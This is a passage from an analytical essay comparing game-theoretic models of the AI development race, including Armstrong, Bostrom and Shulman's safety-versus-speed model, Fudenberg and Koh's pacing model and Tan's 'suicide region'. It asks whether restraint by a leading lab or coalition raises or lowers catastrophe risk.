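A leader that has let others catch up cannot regain its lead if the agreement fails. The race would also resume at a higher speed. Kokotajlo thinks the world might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as it would have had without the delay, which is why Plan A calls for destroying the new data centres.

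This remedy has weaknesses. Each government would have to trust that the other was destroying its own data centres just when trust had broken down. By then, much of the economy might depend on those data centres, since in the scenario AI systems do most paid work by the mid-2030s. And destroying chips would not restore the lead, because the follower would keep everything it had learned from the published research.

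A better reply is that even if an agreement fails, the safety research done under it remains. If the agreement holds for eight years, both sides return to racing knowing much more about how to build safe systems, but if it breaks after one year, the leader may have given up most of its lead for little gain. Alexander considers collapse the biggest risk of moving too slowly, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

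### What is known of China's reasons for speed

Reassurance works only on a follower that is hurrying partly out of fear, and there is little evidence that China is. Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

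They draw mainly on commentary by Western analysts and journalists rather than on Chinese officials' own words. The public evidence could also fit a secret programme, or a shortage of chips that kept China from racing even if it wanted to. Anthropic's report that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private is also slight evidence against the view that China is open and unhurried.

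The clearest statement of ambition comes from a company, Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence in 2025 with more than $53 billion in investment. The American Enterprise Institute cited it as an example of what the United States would face if it stopped alone. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has commercial reasons to talk this way, and Roussel and colleagues report nothing in the announcement about fear of the United States.

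If Rendall and colleagues are right, China was not racing out of fear, so leaders who restrain themselves should not expect it to slow down out of relief. They would, however, avoid starting a race. If Chinese companies hurry mainly for profit, a promise from Washington will not slow them either. Rules from Beijing could, but Beijing might impose them only in exchange for similar American rules. Either way, the case for a mutual agreement is stronger than the case that one side's restraint will spread by itself.

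### Could the follower stop first?

In principle, a follower could also reassure the leader. A follower that is going to lose anyway might prefer to lose to a careful leader than to a hurried one. It would stop and prove that it had stopped, and the leader could then use the extra time to make its system safer. This strategy, called pausing from behind, requires the follower to be almost certain of losing, to expect little benefit from finishing second, and to prefer the leader's victory to an AI takeover. The leader must be able to see the pause and want to use the extra time for safety. A country eight months behind is not certain to lose, and a leading American company has other American companies much closer behind it.

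In the model of Roussel and colleagues, such a pause often changes nothing. When the leader's chance of winning is above about 79%, any *C* high enough to make the follower stop also makes the leader stop, whatever the follower does. When the lead is smaller, the follower's choice matters. If *C* is 3 and the leader's chance is 70%, for example, the leader races if it expects the follower to race and pauses if it expects the follower to pause. But a follower with a 30% chance of winning is hardly resigned to defeat, and resignation was the reason for the follower to pause.

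That result assumes both governments fear a catastrophe equally. A follower that fears it far more than the leader might stop when the leader would otherwise have raced, and its pause could then make a difference. How much depends on how long the leader is willing to wait. If the leader waits only a few months, Kokotajlo's doubt that a few months are enough for alignment applies here too.

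## One-shot race models: lead size, hostility and the number of rivals

In the models of Katzke and Futerman and of Roussel and colleagues, each side either races or holds back. Developers more often have to choose how much speed to give up for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that choice. It gives the clearest form of the claim that a smaller lead means less safety work, but the opposing claim follows from the same formula.

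In this one-shot model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once, at the same time as the others, how careful to be.

### How the leader turns its gap into safety

Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. Here *e* is hostility, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

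Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the follower by a gap of Δ. If the leader picks safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by picking a level just below *s* − Δ. It then wins and can expect a payoff of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower is indifferent when

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, when *s* = Δ/*e*.

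The leader picks a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap Δ is at least *e*. A more careful leader would tempt the follower to cut its own precautions and overtake, while a less careful one would still win but take a needless risk.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which generalises the model, also shows that the follower sets its safety at 1 − *e* times the leader's. The two scores are then equal, so the leader has used up its entire lead. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead plus the follower's safety. A less hostile follower is more careful, and the leader can match that extra care without losing.

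Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is equally hostile. If hostility differs between teams, only the follower's enters the formula, because the follower decides whether to overtake. A coalition can therefore be careful if the follower would not mind losing to it, and has to hurry if the follower dreads its victory, however the coalition itself feels about the follower.

### The ratio in a partial agreement

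Armstrong and colleagues did not discuss agreements that leave a rival outside, but their formula applies if the coalition counts as one team and the follower as the other. The gap, Δ, is the time the follower needs to catch up divided by the delay that complete safety would cause. If complete safety would delay the coalition by 15 months and the follower needs six months to catch up, Δ is 6/15, or 0.4.

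The coalition's safety is its gap divided by the follower's hostility, so with a gap of 0.4 and a hostility of 1, safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If restraint halves the gap, the risk rises to 80%. If it also halves the follower's hostility, the risk is 60% again. People who want to save the lead are worried about the smaller gap, while people who expect restraint to calm the race are counting on lower hostility. Restraint lowers the risk if hostility falls by a larger proportion than the gap does, so a coalition that gives up a quarter of its gap needs the follower's hostility to fall by more than a quarter.

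Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead is enough. Under the formula, a long enough lead is the time that complete safety takes, multiplied by the follower's hostility. If complete safety takes 15 months and hostility is 0.4, six months is enough, and a coalition with an eight-month lead could give up two months at no risk. But if complete safety takes ten years and hostility is 1, extending the lead from 12 months to 24 lowers the risk only from 90% to 80%.

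### Restraint that buys safety and restraint that only costs speed

Δ is the gap between the teams' capabilities before any precautions reduce them. A coalition that spends six months testing and repairing its systems therefore chooses a higher *s* without reducing Δ, whereas a halt with no safety work reduces Δ.

Spending a lead on safety and wasting it can look the same from outside. With a gap of 0.4 and a hostility of 1 again, a coalition that spends the whole gap on safety ends up level with the follower, and the risk is 60%. A coalition that wastes half the gap and spends the rest on safety also ends up level, but the risk is 80%. So the fact that a lead has disappeared is not evidence that restraint was a mistake.

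Safety research can also reduce how much later precautions slow a team down. The model treats the speed lost per unit of safety as fixed, but this is easy to change. If a pause halves the gap to 0.2 while its findings halve that loss, the coalition can again reach a safety level of 0.4, and the risk returns to 60%. At a hostility of 1, this holds whether or not the follower gets the findings.

At lower hostility, sharing safety methods that slow development less has a drawback. Suppose hostility is 0.5 and the gap is 0.1. If only the coalition has these methods, it can maintain complete safety. If the follower has them too, it can be both fast and fairly safe. Overtaking then becomes more attractive, and the coalition can maintain a safety level of only 0.4. This counts against the advice of Rendall and colleagues to publish what the leader learns about alignment, though only in a model where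 the loser's system does no harm. If both sides' systems are dangerous, a safer follower is worth more.

### More rivals, and agreements that remove some

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk over many possible races. They give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, which sets how much ability can matter compared with skipping precautions. With a hostility of 1 and a maximum capability of 0.6, the average risk is 80% for two teams, 85% for three and 90% for five. Risk rises because more teams means a smaller average gap between the best two. Since *n* random points divide a range into *n* + 1 parts that are equal on average, that gap averages 0.2 with two teams, 0.15 with three and 0.1 with five.

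An agreement that merges teams can therefore make up for a smaller gap. On these averages, going from three teams to two offsets the loss of a quarter of the gap, and going from five to two offsets the loss of half. But a coalition's members are the teams in front rather than a random selection, and the leader's closest rival may be among them.

Suppose that A has a capability of 0.60, B 0.55 and C 0.20, all with a hostility of 1. Without an agreement, A leads B by only 0.05, and the risk is 95%. If A and B stop competing with each other, what matters is their lead of 0.40 over C, and the risk falls to 60%. If their agreement also halves that lead, the risk is 80%, which is still lower than with no agreement. The agreement would leave them worse off only if it cut their lead below 0.05.

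The result changes if A and B don't much mind losing to each other. If B's hostility towards A is only 0.1, competition with B would let A be as careful as 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Competition with C already limits A's care to 0.4, so merging A and B gains nothing, and any narrowing of A's lead over C raises the risk. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of China. If months are a rough stand-in for the gap, the American rival limits the leader's care more than China does, unless the rival is less than an eighth as hostile as China. Nobody has measured either level of hostility, but how they compare matters more to the case for a domestic agreement than the length of the lead over China.

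### When teams do not know each other's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*), where *c* is its own capability and *e* is hostility, so its choice doesn't depend on the gap between them. A coalition with a capability of 0.6 and a hostility of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3, even if the follower has narrowed the gap without its knowledge. Halving hostility from 1 raises safety by a third, whereas it doubles safety when the teams know each other's capabilities.

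In this case more teams can mean less risk, because only weak teams cut corners and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. But this exception matters little for dangerous races. By the formulas, with a hostility of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when the capability range is above about 3.8, where the average risk with two teams is already about 5%.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that giving teams more information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, a range of 2 and a hostility of 1, the average risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. At a range of 0.6 and a hostility of 0.5, public information is safer than private, at 60% against 73%, though having no information is still safest, at 40%. A verified agreement has to reveal a good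 deal about each side's strength, so it tends to move a race towards the public case. Whether that makes the race safer depends partly on hostility, and Emery-Xu and colleagues show that it also depends on the role of luck.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the lower-scoring team win sometimes. Their decisiveness parameter, *m*, sets how reliably the higher score wins. A team with a score 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time at *m* = 5 and 99% of the time at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches the earlier one.

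Their equations give the following risks for two teams with public information and a hostility of 1. The gaps come from the example above, not from their paper.

| Decisiveness | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 0.2 | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 5 | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| *m* = 20 | 68% | 83% | 90% |
| No luck | 60% | 80% | 100% |

When luck plays a large part in the race, halving the gap adds six percentage points to the risk, compared with 20 when luck plays none. With that much luck, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, so even evenly matched teams keep some precautions. Hostility still matters a great deal. At *m* = 5, a fall of about an eighth in hostility offsets the halved gap, and if hostility halves as well, the risk drops from 52% to 15%. At *m* = 20, the effects of halving both roughly cancel out, and the risk goes from 68% to 64%.

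Decisiveness also determines whether openness is safe. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with hostility at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When information is public, some followers learn that they are too far behind to bother, and others learn that they are close enough to win by taking risks. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads decide races.

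They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. Once the estimates converged, the United States spent heavily and went ahead with the first test despite worries about igniting the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, a narrow lead is less dangerous now than it will be near the end of development. That favours early restraint if the lead recovers afterwards, as part of it does under Gan's rule, and favours saving the lead for later if it does not.

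The historical evidence is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and they illustrate their results about information with one historical case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information. The 1950s missile race is the most useful case for an AI agreement. Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, the US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A country can race hard because it misjudges the gap, and inspections might have prevented that mistake in this case.

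They also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests add to the danger, both sides take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. When no team knows its capability and hostility is 1, safety falls by half if the two sides' systems contribute equally to the danger. This matters for any agreement that leaves out a follower whose systems could do as much damage as the coalition's.

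### Fragmentation, commitments and pledges

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. If total resources stay the same, the industry puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. They do so because a firm that stays out would still suffer any catastrophe, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work.

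Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but more dangerous if there are more firms than that. An agreement that caps the computing power of two or three leading firms could therefore delay AGI but make it riskier when it came, unless the cap exempted safety work.

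Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that commitments to caution can help. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down as well. If the leader can bind itself before the follower chooses, this result is compatible with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that is too careful gets overtaken.

In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.4 and a hostility of 1, the risk without any commitment is 60%. If the leader commits to a safety of 0.5, the follower overtakes with a safety of just under 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. If the leader commits to 0.8, the follower can win with 0.4, and the risk is 60% again. If the leader commits to complete safety, the follower can win with 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%, because the follower can be careful and still be slightly faster than a very slow leader.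 In this calculation, a modest one-sided commitment is worse than none, and a drastic one is better.

The leader loses either way, and here its own hostility matters, because it would prefer complete safety and defeat only if its hostility were below a third. The commitment works only if the follower trusts it and no third team is close behind. If another team is 0.05 behind the follower, those two race each other and the risk is 95%.

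A promise to share the winnings is easier to accept because it doesn't require the leader to lose. Bova, Müller and Harack's *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Firms pledge part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, which makes losing less bad and so lowers effective hostility. If the winner gives away half and its rivals value the donations as much as their own profits, effective hostility halves. If they value the donations only 80% as much, it falls from 1 to about 0.56. With a gap of 0.2, that lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 64%.

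In Bova and colleagues' version, the pledge takes effect only when every competitor has signed. An outside follower might not sign, but with the same payoffs, a pledge by the coalition alone would still lower the risk to 67%, because the follower fears the coalition's victory. Bova and colleagues also find that firms often gain by joining, since they value the added safety more than the money.

The winner might not pay what it pledged, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might be powerful enough to disrupt the courts. A pledge to share profits also does little to ease a government's fear of military domination, which is a large part of the hostility between the United States and China.

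### What a single round leaves out

A one-shot model takes the size of the lead as given, so it leaves out diffusion and any recovery of lead time after an early halt. The follower can choose how careful to be, but it can't double its spending or close a laboratory. Someone always builds the system, so the model excludes agreements under which nobody does.

Hostility is also a fixed input. The ratio shows how far hostility would have to fall to offset a smaller gap, but not whether restraint would lower it, which is what the two sides in this debate disagree about. Each team also chooses only once, so neither can make its restraint depend on the other's. Armstrong and colleagues left such dynamics out deliberately, and in the abstract of their 2016 version they make their policy lesson conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models.

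*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can wait to deploy a technology until they have learned to make it safer, though the one behind may catch up in the meantime. When hostility is high and the follower is fairly capable, the follower is more dangerous while behind than after catching up, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. In those conditions, a narrower gap lowers the risk in this model, the opposite of what Δ/*e* implies.

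## Models of a race over time: when a rival answers a slowdown with its own

In a race that unfolds over time, a follower can catch up and then slow down too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which each firm sees the other's progress and can change its own speed at any moment. It examines when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

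### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. The safety threshold is the level of capability that the world knows how to handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than full speed and which the firms cannot change.

A disaster can happen only when the more capable of the two systems is above the threshold. It can then strike at any moment, and a greater distance above the threshold can only make it more likely. A pause does not end the danger at once, because the existing system stays above the threshold until safety catches up. A disaster wipes out both firms' future profits.

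Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. In the main example α is 2 and β is 1, so an extra 0.1 of capability raises a firm's profit by about 22%, while an extra 0.1 for its rival lowers it by about 10%. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

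### Racing and pacing

A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm goes at full speed if it is behind. If it is ahead, it chooses when to stop racing and then waits for the follower. Once the two are level, they race up to the threshold if they are below it, move along with it if they are on it, and pause if they are somewhat above it.

The follower therefore goes at full speed under both strategies. Slowing down would not make it safer, because the danger comes from the leader's system and the leader is more willing to wait for a follower that will arrive soon. So a coalition that slows down and sees the follower rushing learns nothing about what the follower will do once it has caught up.

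### The two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger in one number, the effective hazard. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as the actual race, in which the danger may rise over time.

Suppose both firms are level and on the threshold. If they race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 1 − *g* of capability per unit of time, and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). In the example, where *g* is ½, this difference is 0.5. A constant rate of disaster lowers the value of future profits just as discounting does, so racing together beats pacing together when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.5.

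The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival always races. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader slows down, so by slowing down the leader gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, which is 1.0 in the example. If the danger is below that level, the leader prefers to race.

These cutoffs divide the possible races into three regions. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. No equilibrium of the kind studied keeps level firms pacing permanently in this region. Between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1.0, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. The width of the middle region is (1 − *g*)β, which is the value of the rival's slowdown to the leader.

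### What a slowdown is worth to the leader

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle region. The leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly on the threshold, and the follower has 0.10. The leader slows to half speed and stays on the threshold, and the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then paces too, both stay on the threshold and no disaster ever happens. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and has given up its lead for a short period of safety.

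Fudenberg and Koh calculate that the second outcome is worth 0.3396 to the leader, per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. Their formulas give the other values in this table.

| Effective hazard | Leader races from the start | Leader slows, follower paces once level | Leader slows, follower always races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 |
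| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 |

At 0.9, the leader gains about 7% from slowing down if the follower also slows down, and loses 1.5% if it doesn't. So a leader that doesn't know what the follower will do should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-six chance that the follower will slow down too. At 1.2, a brief slowdown benefits the leader even against a follower that always races, because the period of safety is worth more than the lost lead.

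The failed slowdown at 0.9 reduces the leader's profit, but it doesn't make the race more dangerous. The chance of a disaster within one unit of time is 80% if both firms race from the start, and 64% if the leader slows down first and the follower keeps racing. A slowdown by the leader can't raise the danger at any date in this model, because the follower can never get further than the leader would have got by racing. This depends on two assumptions: both firms have the same top speed, and safety advances no matter which of them is in front. Gan's model drops the second assumption, so restraint can raise the total risk there.

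In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead brings profit, but the leader doesn't need it to be careful, unlike in the one-shot model based on the ratio of gap to hostility. Losing the lead reduces the leader's income, and whether that loss is worthwhile depends on what happens after the follower catches up.

A longer lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. If the lead is more than about 0.29 instead of 0.10, the formulas imply that the leader does better by racing than by slowing down immediately, even against a follower that would pace, because its profits would stagnate for longer before the follower arrived. People who want to save the lead assume the opposite, that a leader with more room is more likely to pause. That may be true of a government that wants time for safety work, but not of these firms.

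The follower slows down once it has caught up, even without an agreement or reassurance, because from then on its own speed determines the danger to its own profits. Advocates of restraint usually describe a different mechanism.

### Late starts and hidden work

Whether pacing is an equilibrium depends on the starting point. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader never stops racing, even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much growth by waiting and would be exposed to danger the whole time. A leader that is only somewhat above the threshold may race a little further before it stops. These results count against a plan to race now and pause later, at least for firms that care only about profit.

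So far each firm has been able to see the other's progress. But companies use their best systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between building a system and deploying it. A system earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it. A firm that secretly goes back to full speed can therefore build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead when the rival races in response.

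When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough for pacing to survive. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, and between the two it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same profit parameters and a danger that is constant above the threshold, the formulas give a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61 units of time for a hazard of 0.9 and about 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. The model's time unit does not correspond to a fixed number of months, so these figures show only how quickly the tolerable lag shrinks as the hazard falls. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal systems, because that shortens the lag.

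Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each paces as long as the other does, and if either stops, both race forever. If the danger never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. The threat is believable because, at that level of danger, racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

Faster progress on safety also helps. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms that pace give up less growth. This is a reason to do safety research during a slowdown, although nobody in the model can speed up safety progress.

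The model comes from a working paper and uses illustrative numbers, and nobody has estimated the effective hazard of frontier AI. In the middle region, the model does not determine which equilibrium the firms reach. It also has only two firms, so a coalition that waits for one follower faces no third competitor.

### A follower that gambles while it is behind

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends only on the most capable system, so the follower is harmless until it catches up. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, a state that is behind can cause a disaster by using a technology it doesn't yet understand.

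States in this model have one of three levels of knowledge, and at the third they have mastered the technology. Before that, a state can wait, use the most capable version it can build, or (at the second level) use a simpler version it understands better. In one of the draft's examples, the chance of disaster is 11% if a state uses its most capable version and 1% if it uses the version one step below.

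Suppose that an attempt with the simplest version has a 14% chance of settling the race. For a follower at the first level, that is an 11% chance of disaster and a 3% chance of victory, while for a state at the second level it is a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of victory.

Even the first of these gambles can be rational. Suppose hostility is 0.8, so that losing is 80% as bad as a disaster, and the follower is sure to lose if it waits. A 3% chance of winning, which avoids the loss of 0.8, raises the follower's expected payoff by 0.024. An 11% chance of disaster, which is worse than losing by 0.2, lowers it by 0.022. The follower therefore takes the gamble. If hostility were 0.7, it would do better to wait.

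This is why a hostile follower can become safer when it draws level. But if hostility is moderate, or the simple version has little chance of success, the follower holds back until it has caught up and then both sides use the technology, so parity is more dangerous than a gap. A follower so far behind that it has little hope of winning also holds back, and the total risk is often lowest then. So as a coalition's lead over a hostile rival shrinks, the risk may rise when the follower begins to have a chance, then fall as it draws level. Leaders sometimes take more risks too, in order to win before a desperate follower causes a disaster.

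An extension with three states closely resembles the case of A, B and C. When hostility and the simple version's chance of success are both intermediate, having two states tied for the lead and one behind can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader. A leader might therefore reduce the danger by bringing its closest rival up to its own level of knowledge, even if a third state remains outside.

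Better safety is less reassuring in the draft's model than in Fudenberg and Koh's. In another of the draft's examples, with hostility at 0.3, both states avoid the most capable version when it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. When the chance falls below about 17%, they use it at every stage, and the total risk goes up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better safety raises the level of capability that carries no danger, so firms can advance safely. A coalition's safety research could have either effect, depending on whether it removes the danger or only reduces it.

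The draft is preliminary, and its risk figures are best cases because it reports the safest equilibrium in each case. Its model has only three levels of knowledge, so it can compare a gap with a tie but can't show how small a gap must be before a follower stops gambling.

### When neither side can answer the other

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms show more restraint when the danger is greater. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference in a race to be first. In Tan's model, the first player to deploy artificial general intelligence wins a prize, but both players suffer the same catastrophe if the system turns out to be unsafe.

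Suppose that building the system costs 1, the chance that it is safe is 50%, the catastrophe costs each player 10, and the loser gets no share of the prize. If the prize is *V*, the player that deploys first can expect 0.5*V* − 5 − 1, and the other can expect −5. Both players face the same expected loss of 5 from the catastrophe, so deploying first is better than coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 2.

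Yet deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is above 12. Between 2 and 12, each player would rather deploy than let its rival do so, even though it expects a net loss from deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it: if the damage is 100 instead of 10, the range runs from 2 to 102. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, adds that when the winner takes everything, the region exists for any expected damage above zero.

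Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, and leaves out the case in which neither deploys and nobody bears the risk. A player with a prize between 2 and 12 would wait if it could count on its rival to wait too. But deployment ends the game, so nobody can punish it. And once the prize exceeds 12, somebody will deploy anyway, which gives each player a reason to move just before the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can see the other speed up and can respond. The two models give different results on whether danger deters because a rival has time to react only in Fudenberg and Koh's.

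Tan limits the result to a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is taken as given. The result fits the last step of a race to a decisive system better than the years before it.

A race can get worse when each player believes that its rival's system is less safe than its own. If each thinks that its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, deploying first seems to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 1. That covers the cost of building the system, so each player would deploy even if winning were worth nothing. Many people in democracies would rather their own companies deployed first because they think those companies' systems would be safer, and a coalition of the most cautious developers may be especially prone to this belief.

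Tan's model partly supports preserving a lead. If reliable monitoring shows that the follower will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the fear of coming second and deploy only when doing so is worthwhile in itself. But monitoring also lets the follower see when the leader is close to deploying. The follower may then deploy an unsafe system rather than lose, much like the desperate follower in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Restraint that shrinks a long lead takes away the leader's freedom to wait, and in Tan's model the leader does not regain it at parity.

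One remedy is to share the prize. With the same numbers, giving the loser a quarter of it raises the lower end of the suicide region only from 2 to 4. The region disappears when the loser's share reaches about 45%. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

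### Races with a finish line

Whether a rival can answer restraint with its own also depends on whether the race has a final prize. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of working out a best reply. Pairs of players race through a series of steps. A player that ignores safety moves *s* times as fast as a safe one but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has gained.

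In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than the earnings along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds for the risk of a setback. Two safe players share the prize, while two unsafe players share it *s* times as fast but each keeps its share only if it avoids a setback. Safety is therefore better for the group if the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe player takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safe behaviour spreads through the population only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). When unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off being safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

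Han and colleagues include a conditional player, which starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. In a short race, including this player doesn't change the thresholds, because by the time it responds, the unsafe player is a step ahead and will reach the prize first. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter most, safe and conditional players take over unless the risk of a setback is small. Conditional players do better than always-safe ones when unsafe behaviour is hard to detect.

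Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line either, which is part of the reason pacing can last in it. So the disagreement over whether a rival will answer restraint with restraint is partly about whether the AI race has a finish line. Anthropic expects competition to continue without one, which favours the models in which pacing can last. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months' advantage at the end could be decisive, which favours Tan's model and the short race.

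In a short race, having more than two teams also widens the range of conditions in which players drift away from safety, because at least one unsafe team is more likely to be there to win the prize. If a coalition lets its closest follower catch up and then matches its pace, another team may overtake them both.

These results apply less to catastrophe than to corner-cutting in general. In the basic model, a setback harms only the player that caused it. The thresholds for a short race stay the same if the competitors share the harm, but "better for the group" is still judged only by the competitors' own gains. That is why Han and colleagues can conclude that unsafe development is sometimes worth encouraging.

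Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the same players into networks. When every player had the same number of connections, little changed. When a few players had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer in both short and long races. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole population by targeting a well-connected minority. This gives leading companies some reason to hope that others will follow their example, but the simulated populations had up to about 1,000 players, and a contest between two states has no large population that could imitate a leader.

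### Level competitors and discouraged laggards

In two papers, from 1985 and 1987, the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled patent races in which firms spend money to reach an invention first and can see their rivals' progress. A firm that is well behind would have to spend a lot for a small chance of winning, so it gives up or spends little, and the leader can then ease off. Firms spend the most when they are level, because a little extra spending may then decide the race. Economists have since tested this pattern in laboratory experiments.

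Applied to AI, the patent models suggest that a coalition should not let the follower get close, because a follower that had given up would start trying again and the coalition would have to hurry too. Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding about rivals who learn that they are close supports the same conclusion.

Fudenberg and Koh point out that their model differs from patent-race models mainly because research in a patent race puts nobody in danger. If the effective hazard in their model is below the lower cutoff, level firms race, just as patent racers do. The models' predictions conflict only when the danger is high enough for firms to prefer a slower race. The patent models may therefore suit competition over ordinary AI products but not competition over dangerous systems.

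The other difference is that development has no direct cost in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so their follower has no reason to give up. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and a follower that expects to lose that money may well quit. If it does, a coalition that slows down before the danger is high could bring the rival back into the race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* discusses races in which a follower drops out once it is far enough behind, and suggests that effort and corner-cutting would peak around the point where the follower is about to drop out, rather than at parity. The draft leaves this conjecture for future work. If it is right, a coalition is in the most dangerous position when its lead is just long enough to keep its rival on the verge of giving up, and either a longer or a shorter lead would be safer.

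## Simulations of a leader that pauses while its rival continues

In most of the simulations in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, unlike the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model and the gambling follower in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which both respond to the leader. The simulations weigh the harm from a smaller lead against the benefit of extra safety work, and they also account for a slower leader leaving the follower less to copy.

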